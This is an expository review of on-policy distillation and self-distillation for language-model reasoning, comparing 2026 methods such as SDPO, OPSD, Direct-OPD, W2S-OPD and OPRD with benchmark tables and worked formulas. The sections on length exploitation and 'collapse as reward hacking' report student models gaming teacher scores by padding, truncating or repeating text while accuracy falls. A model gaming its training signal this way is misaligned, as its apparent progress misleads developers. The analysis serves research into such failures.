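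A small example in *PAST* (2026) shows how little of a teacher's ability a student may learn. Suppose an answer is a string of ten 0s and 1s, and is correct if all ten are the same. A student that picks each digit at random succeeds 2 times in 1,024. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's completed answer and always chooses that digit, so any answer it writes itself is correct. But the student can't predict the last digit from the earlier ones. Averaged over the student's answers, the teacher therefore chooses 0 and 1 equally often at every position. The student already does this, so training changes nothing.

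A worked solution differs from a hidden prize in that a given training problem comes with much the same solution every time. The student can therefore match its teacher by memorising, which would raise its score on those problems without helping on others. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, found this pattern in programming. They tested a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), whose teacher sees one of the student's successful attempts and any error messages. An earlier report had found that SDPO beat reward alone, but it had tested students on the problems they trained on, holding back only some of the checks. Adhinarta and colleagues kept half of the problems for testing. After 200 training steps, the students' scores had changed by the following numbers of points:

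| Student | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | Reward alone, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

On new problems, the Olmo student scored well below both the untrained model and the version trained on reward. Qwen3-14B's half-point loss is too small to mean much.

SDPO also damaged skills outside the training subject. When Qwen3-8B trained with SDPO on questions in one of four sciences, its average score on the other three and on using software tools fell by 7.1 to 16.6 points. When it trained with reward alone, that average rose by about one point. Both methods raised scores in the training subject by similar amounts, so a test limited to that subject would not have shown the loss.

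### Gains that don't come from the solution

OPSD has done better than SDPO in competition mathematics. *VISTA* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 61.8% across three contests before training, 64.0% after reward training and 64.8% after OPSD. These figures use the best checkpoint for each contest, which inflates the trained models' scores.

OPSD treats the teacher's probabilities as a better target than the student's own at every token. Ding and colleagues call this the teacher-superiority assumption and see it as a weakness, because a teacher given the solution may favour words that make no sense without it. In one example, the teacher continued the student's work by referring to what "we saw in the reference solution". Before any adjustment, the teacher mentioned the solution in 63% of its own answers.

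The remedy, VISTA, changes the teacher, as RAIL does. When the student's final answer is correct, VISTA finds the tokens where the teacher and student disagree most (16 per answer in the best setting) and moves the teacher's probabilities towards the student's. The student trains on the teacher's targets as usual. This raised the average score to 66.9% and reduced the teacher's mentions of the solution to 48%. Moving the teacher towards the student on wrong answers instead gave an average score of 64.5%, slightly below ordinary OPSD.

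But the gains from OPSD may have little to do with the teacher seeing the solution. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and OPSD usually runs the teacher in this mode while the student writes without it. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the mode and the solution separately. Tested with thinking off, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 19.3%. Students of a thinking teacher scored 33.1% if it saw the right solution, 33.2% if it saw the solution to another problem, and 44.6% if it saw none. These students had mostly learned to think at length even with the mode turned off. With thinking on, the untrained model scored 63.1%, so a developer who can accept longer answers gains almost nothing from the training.

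In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) got similar results. With thinking off, students of three model sizes scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher when their teacher was given only the problem than when it was also given the solution. The 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) also found that a solution to the wrong problem sometimes worked better than a solution to the right one.

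Qiu and Agarwal's tests suggest one reason. On problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times in a row, showing it the solution raised its success rate from 1% to 64%. But when models of all three sizes were given the solution and student work containing an error, they detected the error only 13% to 25.5% of the time. A teacher can use the solution to reach the right answer without detecting where the student went wrong. This test relied on the models' written judgments. Their token probabilities could in principle carry more information, but those did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones either.

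A teacher that already has the answer also has little need to express doubt or check its work. Adhinarta and colleagues cite several studies in which training on such a teacher made students less likely to write words like "wait" or correct themselves. This matters most for models that already reason at length. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes experiments in which hidden information lowered such models' scores by up to 17% in relative terms but helped models trained to answer directly. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse whether its teacher saw the full solution, only the final answer or an unrelated problem. Since it got worse even with the unrelated problem, hidden information can't be the only cause.

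The same thing happens with images. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), which concerns a different method from Choudhury and Sodhi's, the teacher sees a close-up of the relevant part of a picture, while the student sees the whole picture and can use a tool to zoom in. The teacher never needs the tool, and training on its answers made the student use the tool less.

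## A 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that lowers a stronger student's mathematics score

A student can also lose skill simply because its teacher is worse at the task. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, applied ordinary on-policy distillation (OPD) to R1-Distill-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had scored 56.7% on AIME 2024. Its teacher, JustRL-1.5B, scored 51.3%. Training lowered the student's score to roughly 50%.

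After training, the student scores below the untrained student, the strictest of the three baselines. The loss is only about two problems, but each score averages 32 attempts at every problem, so unlucky sampling probably doesn't explain it. However, the result comes from one pair of models and one contest.

### Why the student ends up near its teacher

OPD's objective is lowest when the student matches its teacher exactly, so wherever the 7B student favoured a better step than its teacher did, training made that step less likely. More training only brought the student closer to the teacher.

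The same pull helps a student that starts out behind. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and used it to teach Qwen3-8B, which is twice its size. The Qwen3-8B scores below are averages over four mathematics contests and three programming tests:

| Student and subject | Before | Teacher | After OPD |
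|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 51.3 | about 50 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 17.0 | 48.8 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 57.6 | 61.5 | 58.7 |

In mathematics, each student finished within three points of its much smaller teacher. One student's score fell because it started above its teacher's, and the other's rose because it started below. A developer can therefore get an early warning by scoring the teacher and student on the task before training. This check won't catch every failure, because a teacher that outscores its student can fail too. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective.

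The gain from 17.0 to 46.5 is also less impressive than it looks, because Qwen3-8B ran with its thinking mode off. In Adhinarta and colleagues' tests, turning that mode on more than tripled the same model's score. Doing so might have helped more than the teacher did, though it would have made the answers longer. R1-Distill-7B already reasons at length, so its starting score is a fairer baseline.

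A student that improves at mathematics could get worse at other tasks. Yu and colleagues tested the mathematics student on two benchmarks outside its training subject. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, OPD raised its score from 38.9 to 54.4, above the teacher's 51.8. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, its score fell from 26.3 to 25.9, close to the teacher's 26.0. When they taught mathematics and programming together, the student's score on one programming test, MBPP+, fell from 70.0 to 69.5. Both losses are small enough to be noise.

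A weak teacher can do similar damage even when the student isn't trained. In *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two models took turns writing a single chain of reasoning, and the stronger one gave the final answer. The stronger model, which had 4 billion parameters, got 96.9% of 128 mathematics questions right on its own. With a 1.7-billion-parameter partner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, it got 89.8%, the same as that partner scored alone. With a partner trained specifically to share the reasoning with another model, it got 96.1%, one question fewer than it got right on its own.

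### Transferring the change instead of the policy

JustRL-1.5B was a poor model to copy, but reinforcement learning had raised its own AIME 2024 score from 28.5% to 51.3%. Feng and colleagues therefore transfer only what that training changed. Their method, Direct-OPD, compares the teacher with the same model before reinforcement learning and rewards the student for tokens that the teacher's training made more likely.

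The justification comes from a standard result about reinforcement learning with an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Such training maximises:

average reward − β × KL(new policy from old policy)

The constant β sets the strength of the anchor. The policy that maximises this expression gives each answer y the probability:

new(y) = old(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that this is the best policy, solve the formula for the reward and substitute it into the first expression, which becomes:

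β log Z − β × KL(policy in training from best policy)

The first term is the same whatever policy the model learns. The second is a penalty that disappears only when the model reaches the best policy. Taking logarithms of the formula for the best policy gives:

log(new(y)/old(y)) = reward(y)/β − log Z

Z depends on the question but not on the answer, so for any one question the log-ratio equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant. If β is 0.5, an answer with a reward of 1 has a log-ratio two units higher than an answer with a reward of 0. Anyone with the two checkpoints can therefore rank answers by reward without seeing the original reward.

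The equation is exact only if training used such an anchor and reached the optimum. Feng and colleagues set the anchor to zero when they trained their own small models, and so did Yu and colleagues. The log-ratio for these teachers still reflects what training changed, but it needn't be proportional to the reward.

Direct-OPD uses the log-ratio as the student's reward and anchors the student to its own starting policy with strength α. By the same result, the student's target is:

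target = student's start × (teacher after / teacher before)^(1/α), rescaled to add up to one

Suppose a student is solving an equation and the next word can be "factor", "expand" or "guess". Factoring is the best choice. With invented probabilities and α = 1:

| Next word | Student's start | Teacher before | Teacher after | Log-ratio | Direct-OPD target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.69 | 0.85 |
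| expand | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.12 |
| guess | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.69 | 0.03 |

Ordinary OPD would train the student towards the probabilities in the "teacher after" column, cutting its probability of factoring from 0.70 to 0.40. Direct-OPD raises that probability to 0.85, even though the teacher is less likely to factor than the student. A stronger anchor makes the change smaller, and with α = 2 the target is 0.79.

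The method still assumes that changes that helped the teacher will also help the student. Suppose the small model makes so many mistakes when factoring that its training halves the probability of "factor", doubles that of "expand" and leaves that of "guess" unchanged. With α = 1, the student's probability of factoring would fall to 0.41, about as low as under ordinary OPD.

### Results, and the comparison with reward alone

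With the same teacher that had lowered its score, R1-Distill-7B now improved. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after Direct-OPD:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, after its own training | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |

R1-Distill-7B scored about 13 points higher on AIME 2024 than it had after ordinary OPD. Qwen3-4B gained five points from a teacher that scored 21 points below it. Feng and colleagues tested only mathematics, so these results can't rule out losses in other subjects.

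They also compared the method with training R1-Distill-7B on reward alone. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning, saved a checkpoint every 300 steps, and transferred the change at each checkpoint to the 7B student. From the 600-step checkpoint onwards, the transfer gave higher scores on AIME 2025 than direct training had reached in a comparable time. The 300-step checkpoint was less useful. In a second pair, transferring a change from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B matched direct training at 63.5%.

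The small model took about 160 hours to train for 1,500 steps on 32 A100 processors, and the 7B model took about 320. The transfer added four hours on eight processors. A developer who has to train the teacher first saves about half the computing time, and one who can download both checkpoints saves nearly all of it. Feng and colleagues compared the two routes at the same number of steps, so direct training might still catch up if it ran longer.

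### How long and how far to follow the teacher

The log-ratio is reliable only on text that the teacher pair handles sensibly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, point out that the ratio of two negligible probabilities can be enormous. If the teacher gave a token a probability of one in a billion before training and one in a million afterwards, the ratio is 1,000. In the example above, a fourth word with this ratio would rise from a probability of 0.001 under the student to about 0.38.

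Direct-OPD reduces this risk by scoring only the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability at each point. A strong enough anchor also keeps the student from drifting into text where neither version of the teacher is reliable, but if it is too strong, the student can't learn the change. Feng and colleagues found that the best strength differed between pairs of models, so they adjust α during training, raising it when the average log-ratio over the student's likely tokens is positive and lowering it when negative.

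A higher average log-ratio doesn't necessarily mean a better student. After 40 training steps on answers cut off at about 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% over the two AIME contests. With a limit of about 6,000 tokens, its average log-ratio rose further, but it scored only 45.6%. Both scores are above its starting average of 42.6%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the log-ratio becomes unreliable late in a long answer, where the text is increasingly unlike what the small models would write.

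### Contrasting two weak models

Yu and colleagues' own method, W2S-OPD, builds an artificial teacher by taking the student's starting scores for each token and adding the difference between the scores of a better and a worse weak model. It then trains the student to match this teacher. For a single token, the training target has the same form as Direct-OPD's.

When the pair was the 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, W2S-OPD raised Qwen3-8B's mathematics average to 51.8, compared with 46.5 for ordinary OPD and 48.8 for the teacher. In programming, the student reached 60.9, still just below its teacher. The small loss on IFBench became a small gain, from 26.3 to 27.0. Each training step took about 20% longer than in ordinary OPD.

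Neither weak model needs special training. Yu and colleagues also contrasted the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 14.9 in mathematics, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which averaged 1.7. The student's average rose from 17.0 to 23.0, even though both models were weaker than the student. Replacing the smaller model with a better one of 1.7 billion parameters reduced the gain, apparently because the two weak models then differed less. A third version, which contrasted a small model given a correct hint with the same model given a wrong hint, added only 1.4 points.

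The size of the added difference matters here too. If it is too small, the student learns less than it would from ordinary OPD. If it is too large, scores fall on most of the tests.

### Going past the teacher

A related method, ExOPD, pushes the student beyond its teacher but does not protect a student that is already stronger than its teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary OPD is equivalent to reinforcement learning that gives equal weight to a reward, which is the log-ratio of the teacher to a reference model, and an anchor to that reference model. ExOPD gives the reward more weight, a change called reward extrapolation.

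In one test, a 4-billion-parameter student learned from a copy of the same model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. Before training, the student averaged 15.4 in mathematics and the teacher 46.0. Ordinary OPD raised the student's score to 46.5, and a weight of 1.25 raised it to 48.0. A weight of 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores, which the paper attributes to the student favoring tokens with excessively large log-ratios.

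When the teacher is weaker than the student, the choice of reference matters. In the three-word example, a weight of 1.25 gives "factor" a target of 0.46 if the reference is the teacher before its training, and 0.33 if it is the student's starting policy. Both are far below the student's original 0.70. The second is also below the teacher's 0.40, because the method extends the whole difference between student and teacher, including the part where the student was right.

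### Letting the verifier choose the direction

All of these methods can mislead the student when the teacher's change was a bad one for it. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, therefore go back to training on verifiable rewards and use the teacher only to adjust the size of each update. Their method, on-policy reverse distillation (OPRD), works as follows:

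1. Calculate the update that the verifiable reward would make to the student's token scores.
2. Find the direction in which the teacher's own training moved its scores at the same point in the text.
3. Enlarge the part of the student's update that lies along this direction, usually by half, and leave the rest unchanged.

In the example, suppose the student writes "factor" and its final answer is right, giving an advantage of 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the scores of "factor", "expand" and "guess" by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, before multiplying by the step size. The teacher's training favoured "factor" over "guess", and the part of the update in that direction is +0.2 for "factor" and −0.2 for "guess". OPRD adds half of that part to the update, which makes the changes +0.4, −0.2 and −0.2. If the answer is wrong, with an advantage of −1, every sign flips, and OPRD moves the student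 away from the teacher's choice faster than ordinary training would.

Updates that disagree with the teacher's change are unreliable early on, when the student still gets most answers wrong. OPRD therefore starts by enlarging only the updates that agree and phases in the others. When Park and colleagues instead enlarged only the agreeing updates, by a fixed amount throughout training, the student's answers grew towards the length limit and its scores began to fall. When they did the same with only the disagreeing updates, scores quickly dropped to nearly zero. A version that enlarged only the agreeing updates, but gradually stopped doing so, also learned quickly and avoided the decline.

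They compared the methods on AIME 2024, on logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, and on string manipulation. The teachers had 4 billion parameters and the students 8 billion. Scores for trained students are averages over five points during training, so they reward fast learning as well as a good final result:

| How the student learned | AIME 2024 | Logic puzzles | Strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
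| *Untrained student* | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 13.2 |
| *Teacher* | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| Reward alone | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 | 45.4 |
| Ordinary OPD | 46.9 | 55.0 | 35.1 | 45.7 |
| Self-distillation with the teacher's solution | 15.9 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| Direct-OPD | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 | 37.8 |
| W2S-OPD | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 | 49.2 |
| OPRD | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 | 60.8 |

OPRD did best on every task. Self-distillation with a correct solution written by the weak teacher lowered the AIME score by almost ten points, the only result below the untrained student's.

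Direct-OPD did worse than ordinary OPD here, the reverse of Feng and colleagues' result. One reason may be that Park and colleagues chose teachers that were better than the untrained student, and copying works well in that case. They also took the settings for Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD from the original papers, although both methods are sensitive to how strongly the student follows the teacher's change. The eleven-point gap between two methods with such similar targets suggests that these details matter a lot. The comparison doesn't show how OPRD would do with a student that starts ahead of its teacher, as R1-Distill-7B did.

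OPRD also needs a verifier and a student that sometimes succeeds. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the update is zero and OPRD has nothing to enlarge. This happened when a 1.7-billion-parameter student tried the logic puzzles and most of its answers were invalid. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, OPRD stayed below 20%, while ordinary OPD reached 40.5% because its signal doesn't depend on the student succeeding.

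Response length caused another failure. On a puzzle about rotating a coloured cube, training had made the teacher's answers better but also much shorter. OPRD amplified the shortening, and the student stalled at 52.5%, below its score when trained with reward alone. When Park and colleagues instead measured the teacher's change from step 30 of its training, after most of the shortening had happened, the student reached 89.5%.

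### Trying out a teacher's change before training

The formula for the Direct-OPD target also offers a way to check a teacher without training the student. Yang, Li and colleagues generate text from the target by combining the token scores of the student and the two versions of the teacher. They tried four checkpoints of a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher in each of three subjects, with a 4-billion-parameter student. In mathematics and instruction following, the combined model performed about as well as students trained with Direct-OPD. In programming, it did so for three checkpoints but did much worse than the trained student for the earliest one, so the check could have led a developer to reject a useful teacher.

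The check works better if it ignores increases for tokens to which both versions of the teacher assign negligible probability. In programming, the combined model scored higher than the small teacher with this rule, but lower without it. The developer also has to read some of the output. In instruction following, the latest checkpoint produced higher scores but short, collapsed responses, so the researchers used an earlier one.

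## Teachers whose scores mislead although they outperform the student

JustRL-1.5B lowered the score of R1-Distill-7B, a larger student that was already better at mathematics. A teacher that outperforms its student can also fail, because in on-policy distillation (OPD) the teacher only scores the student's attempts, and its scores needn't favour the better ones. A strong model may give a correct but clumsy solution as low a probability as a wrong one, and may give a page of repetition a high probability because repeated text is easy to predict.

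### Four teachers for one student

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* compares four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pretrained. Two were the ordinary chat models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and the other two were the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics. That training raised the 1.7B model's score on AIME 2025 from 9.8% to 32.5%, and the 4B model scored 57.1% after it. Every model ran with its thinking mode off.

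The strongest teacher did worst. Its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025 throughout training, while the smaller of the two reinforcement-trained teachers produced the best student. But the paper's main results give the first student 9.4%, or 13.5% with a limit on extreme scores called clipping. The runs that stayed near 2% also used clipping, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The main results, in per cent, are:

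| How Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned | AIME 2025 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Reward alone | 4.9 | 22.4 |
| OPD, 1.7B reinforcement-trained teacher | 10.6 | 28.1 |
| OPD, 4B reinforcement-trained teacher | 9.4 | 26.7 |

If the 2% figure is right, the student ended about three points below the reward-only baseline, though still above its untrained score. If the table is right, the student beat both scores, and it did only slightly worse with the stronger teacher than with the weaker one. The untrained score is also easy to beat, because the untrained student could already reach many answers that it rarely gave on a single attempt. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved about as many problems as the trained students.

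The strong teacher gave better results with a student closer to its own level. The chat model Qwen3-1.7B, as the student, averaged 34.4% over four contests after clipped OPD with the 4B teacher, and 33.4% with either the 1.7B teacher or reward alone. The 4B teacher averaged 54.0%, about 20 points above the reward-only student, but using it added about one point to the student's average.

### Measuring whether the scores favour correct attempts

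To explain the failure, the paper introduces a measure called informativeness. It takes the average teacher advantage over the tokens in each attempt, then compares correct attempts with wrong ones:

informativeness = average for correct attempts − average for wrong attempts

An attempt whose three tokens score +0.2, −0.4 and −0.1 has an average of −0.1. Suppose that two teachers score the same four attempts, with these averages:

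| Attempt | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| First correct attempt | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Second correct attempt | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| First wrong attempt | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Second wrong attempt | −0.9 | −0.4 |

Teacher A's informativeness is −0.2 − (−0.8) = +0.6, and teacher B's is −0.7 − (−0.3) = −0.4. Negative averages are normal because the student wrote the text and tends to give it a higher probability than the teacher does. Training with either teacher therefore lowers the probability of most of what the student writes. Teacher A lowers it most for wrong attempts, while teacher B lowers it most for correct ones, even if B would solve every problem itself.

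In the experiment, informativeness stayed near zero for the two teachers that were ordinary chat models. Their students improved quickly on easier problems, then stalled on AIME 2025. The strongest teacher's informativeness stayed negative, and its student's accuracy dropped early and never rose far. The smaller reinforcement-trained teacher's informativeness began negative and later rose above zero, and its student then overtook the other students.

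The paper concludes that informativeness "precisely predicts" how a run will go, which is a strong claim to base on four runs. A developer who measured informativeness before training would have rejected the best teacher, because its value was negative at that point. Informativeness also changes as the student changes, so a rising value may partly be a result of successful training. Finally, the developer needs correct answers to calculate it, and with those they could train on reward alone.

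Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, tested the scores at individual tokens. They had the student finish an attempt many times from each likely next token and counted how often each choice led to a correct answer. Suppose the student gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "but" 0.4, and these lead to a correct answer 30% and 80% of the time. The student's average success rate is then 50%. The best small change to each token's score is proportional to:

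probability × (success rate after this token − average success rate)

The ideal change is −0.12 for "so" and +0.12 for "but". The gradient alignment score compares the direction of this change with the direction of the change the teacher would cause. It is 1 if they match, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated.

On yes-or-no reading questions with Qwen3-1.7B as the student, the score averaged 0.058 on wrong attempts and 0.001 on correct ones. Most of the teacher's influence on wrong attempts, and nearly all of it on correct ones, therefore had little to do with reaching the right answer. Some disagreements were only about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4". The method needs 45,000 to 200,000 extra completions per question, so it is suited to research but not to routine checks.

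### How longer or shorter answers can score better

The average teacher advantage can also rise without any improvement in reasoning. Suppose a student's reasoning takes up T₀ tokens with a total advantage of A, and the student then adds filler until the answer is T tokens long. If the filler has an average advantage of f, the whole answer has an average of:

A/T + f × (T − T₀)/T

If the reasoning is 100 tokens long and A is −50, the average is −0.5. Both models can predict filler such as a repeated sentence almost perfectly, so f is close to zero. Adding 900 tokens of filler raises the average to −0.05, even though the reasoning is no better.

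Cutting an answer short can also raise its average score. Suppose the first ten tokens restate the problem and score +0.2 each, and the next 90 contain the reasoning and score −0.3 each. The full answer averages −0.25 per token, but an answer that stops after the restatement averages +0.2.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* calls this length exploitation and reports both kinds. When the 4B reinforcement-trained teacher taught the chat model Qwen3-1.7B, the student's answers grew until they reached the length limit. When the 1.7B reinforcement-trained teacher taught the base model, the student came to write only very short, safe openings. In both runs, the average advantage rose while accuracy fell.

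The formula doesn't fully explain why students start to write filler. OPD normally trains each token only on its own advantage, so the token that begins a stretch of filler gets no credit for what follows. A longer answer can dilute the penalty on bad reasoning, but something else has to make the answer longer first.

### Collapse as reward hacking

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, offer one explanation. They compared a successful run, in which JustRL-1.5B taught the weaker R1-Distill-1.5B, with a failed one, in which Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The results are for the AIME contests of 2024 to 2026:

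| Model | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Answers at the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before OPD | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after OPD | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before OPD | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after OPD | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

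Almost every answer from the second student ran into the limit, yet its accuracy was about five points higher than before training. The scoring program accepts the last boxed answer even if more text follows, so the student probably reached some answers and then failed to stop. It clearly became a worse model to use, despite the higher accuracy.

Cui and colleagues report no reward-only run. The closest substitute is a run in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, where the same base model averaged 6.3% on these three contests after training on reward alone. The collapsed student scored about a point lower, but the comparison is rough because the training data and length limits differed.

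They attribute this to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the reward was not meant to encourage. They sorted the untrained students' answers into ten equal groups by average teacher advantage. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, answers in the higher-scoring groups were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy was near zero even in the top group, and higher-scoring answers were longer and more repetitive. Qwen3-4B therefore gave higher scores to bad answers even before training began, although its own answers were not severely repetitive. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern with teachers of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters.

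Training worked as intended, in that the loss fell smoothly and the student came to favour the kinds of answers the teacher scored highly. A developer who watched only the loss and the average advantage would have seen nothing wrong.

Even in the successful run, Cui and colleagues found no problem that the student could solve after OPD but not before it, if the untrained student had up to 1,024 attempts. The untrained student solved 73 of the 90 problems and the trained one solved 65. The gap overstates the loss, because only the untrained student got extra attempts on problems it had missed. Still, the results suggest that OPD mostly made existing solutions more likely rather than adding new ones.

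### A token the student can't learn

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, traced a similar collapse to the student and teacher using different tokens to mark the end of an answer. The student was also Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the teacher was Qwen3-8B. Whenever the student ended an answer with its usual token, the teacher gave that token almost no probability, so the student learned not to end its answers.

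The student also failed to learn the teacher's end marker. If the student gives a token a probability of p and writes it, one small training step changes that probability by an amount roughly proportional to:

advantage × p × (1 − p)²

For the same advantage, the change is about 1,250 times smaller at p = 0.0001 than at p = 0.5. The student would also write such a token only once in 10,000 opportunities. The student therefore lost its own end marker long before it could learn the teacher's.

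Two tests support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues treated the two end markers as the same token in one test and ignored the scores on end markers in the other. Each change cut the share of training attempts that hit the length limit from 95% to 25%.

Because all tokens share the model's parameters, a bad score on one also affects the others. When Zhang and colleagues updated the student on a single token, that token's probability almost always moved in the direction of its advantage, but in ordinary training it did so only about half the time. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the end marker accounted for 32% of the influence between positions in one sample of 200.

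Once the student starts repeating itself, the teacher no longer corrects it much. Qwen3-8B rarely repeated itself when it answered from the beginning, but did so more often when it continued the student's repetitive text. Measures of agreement between the two models therefore don't reveal the problem. At each step, Zhang and colleagues added up the teacher's probability on tokens that were among both models' 16 most likely. The total was 0.988 in the collapsed run and 0.989 after they aligned the end markers.

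The end marker might also explain some of what Cui and colleagues saw. A marker with an advantage of −20 lowers the average of a 1,000-token answer by 0.02, while an answer that reaches the limit has no marker and so avoids this penalty. This would help put unfinished answers in the top groups. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test the Qwen3-4B teacher. Cui and colleagues' student also recovered when they trained it only on finished answers, which still contained end markers, so the marker probably wasn't the only cause.

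### Training only on problems the student fails

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Correcting or Continuing?* that some students fell below their untrained scores. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student that already solved about 90% of the training problems. They trained the student only on problems it got right at most three-quarters of the time.

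Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell in all five directly compared versions of the experiment. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, the probability of all five results going in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.063. The paper's headline figure of 0.0078 includes three more results, one of which appears to come from training without a teacher.

The size of the loss is very uncertain. Three runs of the same version changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The untrained student scored 46.7% on one test and 40.0% on two others, a difference of two problems.

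Yang and colleagues think the teacher reinforces mistakes because it scores each token based on the text before it. After a wrong step, the most probable continuation may follow from the mistake, as in Thinking Machines' frying-pan riddle. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the student became less accurate as its probabilities moved closer to the teacher's.

This seems to conflict with *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, where the teacher's scores were more useful on wrong attempts. But that study measured individual updates without training the student on them. Its method also works only at points where some next tokens lead to success more often than others. The teacher's scores may help at those points and still do harm over a whole training run in which many attempts can no longer succeed.

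The same training code raised another student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 grade-school problems, so a general fault in the code is unlikely. However, that experiment also changed the teacher and the difficulty of the problems. To show that training on problems the student fails causes the harm, Yang and colleagues would have to train the original student on problems it usually solves and keep everything else the same.

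### Students that tolerate noisy scores

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, found that wrong scores may matter little. They called a score on the tokens stating the final answer noisy if it was negative for a correct answer or positive for a wrong one. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, 30.6% of attempts had noisy scores from a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% from a 235-billion-parameter teacher. The larger teacher gave negative scores to nearly all answers, correct or not.

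They then trained one student on all attempts, one only on attempts with noisy scores, and one only on the rest. All three ended with about the same accuracy.

This is good evidence that errors on the final answer do little damage, but it is weaker evidence about errors elsewhere. By the time a student states its answer, the reasoning has usually made that answer easy to predict, and Ding and Zhang show that tokens the student gives a high probability have almost no effect on training. An attempt whose answer gets a noisy score may still get useful scores on its reasoning. The experiment also used the chat model as its student, which coped better with a strong teacher in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*.

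Another of their tests more strongly challenges the idea that students learn from the teacher's judgement. They dropped the teacher and gave a fixed advantage of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. This worked about as well as OPD. A fixed advantage of +0.2 made the answers shrink to almost nothing within 40 steps. Much of the gain from OPD may therefore come from making the student less likely to write improbable tokens, which any mostly negative scores would do.

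Ding and Zhang developed this into an unsupervised method, on-policy self-adaptation (OPSA), which gives larger penalties where the student is less certain what to write next. Averaged over three mathematics contests, the results were:

| How Qwen3-1.7B learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, thinking off | 9.6% |
| Untrained, thinking on | 35.2% |
| Unsupervised training towards its own majority answers | 11.8% |
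| OPD with a 4-billion-parameter teacher | 22.2% |
| Reward alone | 24.8% |
| OPSA | 35.8% |

With thinking mode off, the OPD student, which learned from a teacher, gained almost 13 points. But it still scored below the reward-only baseline, far below the better unsupervised method, and 13 points below the untrained student with thinking on. The OPD student might also have done better with thinking on, as OPSA did when it rose to 40.7%, but Ding and Zhang didn't test the OPD student in that mode.

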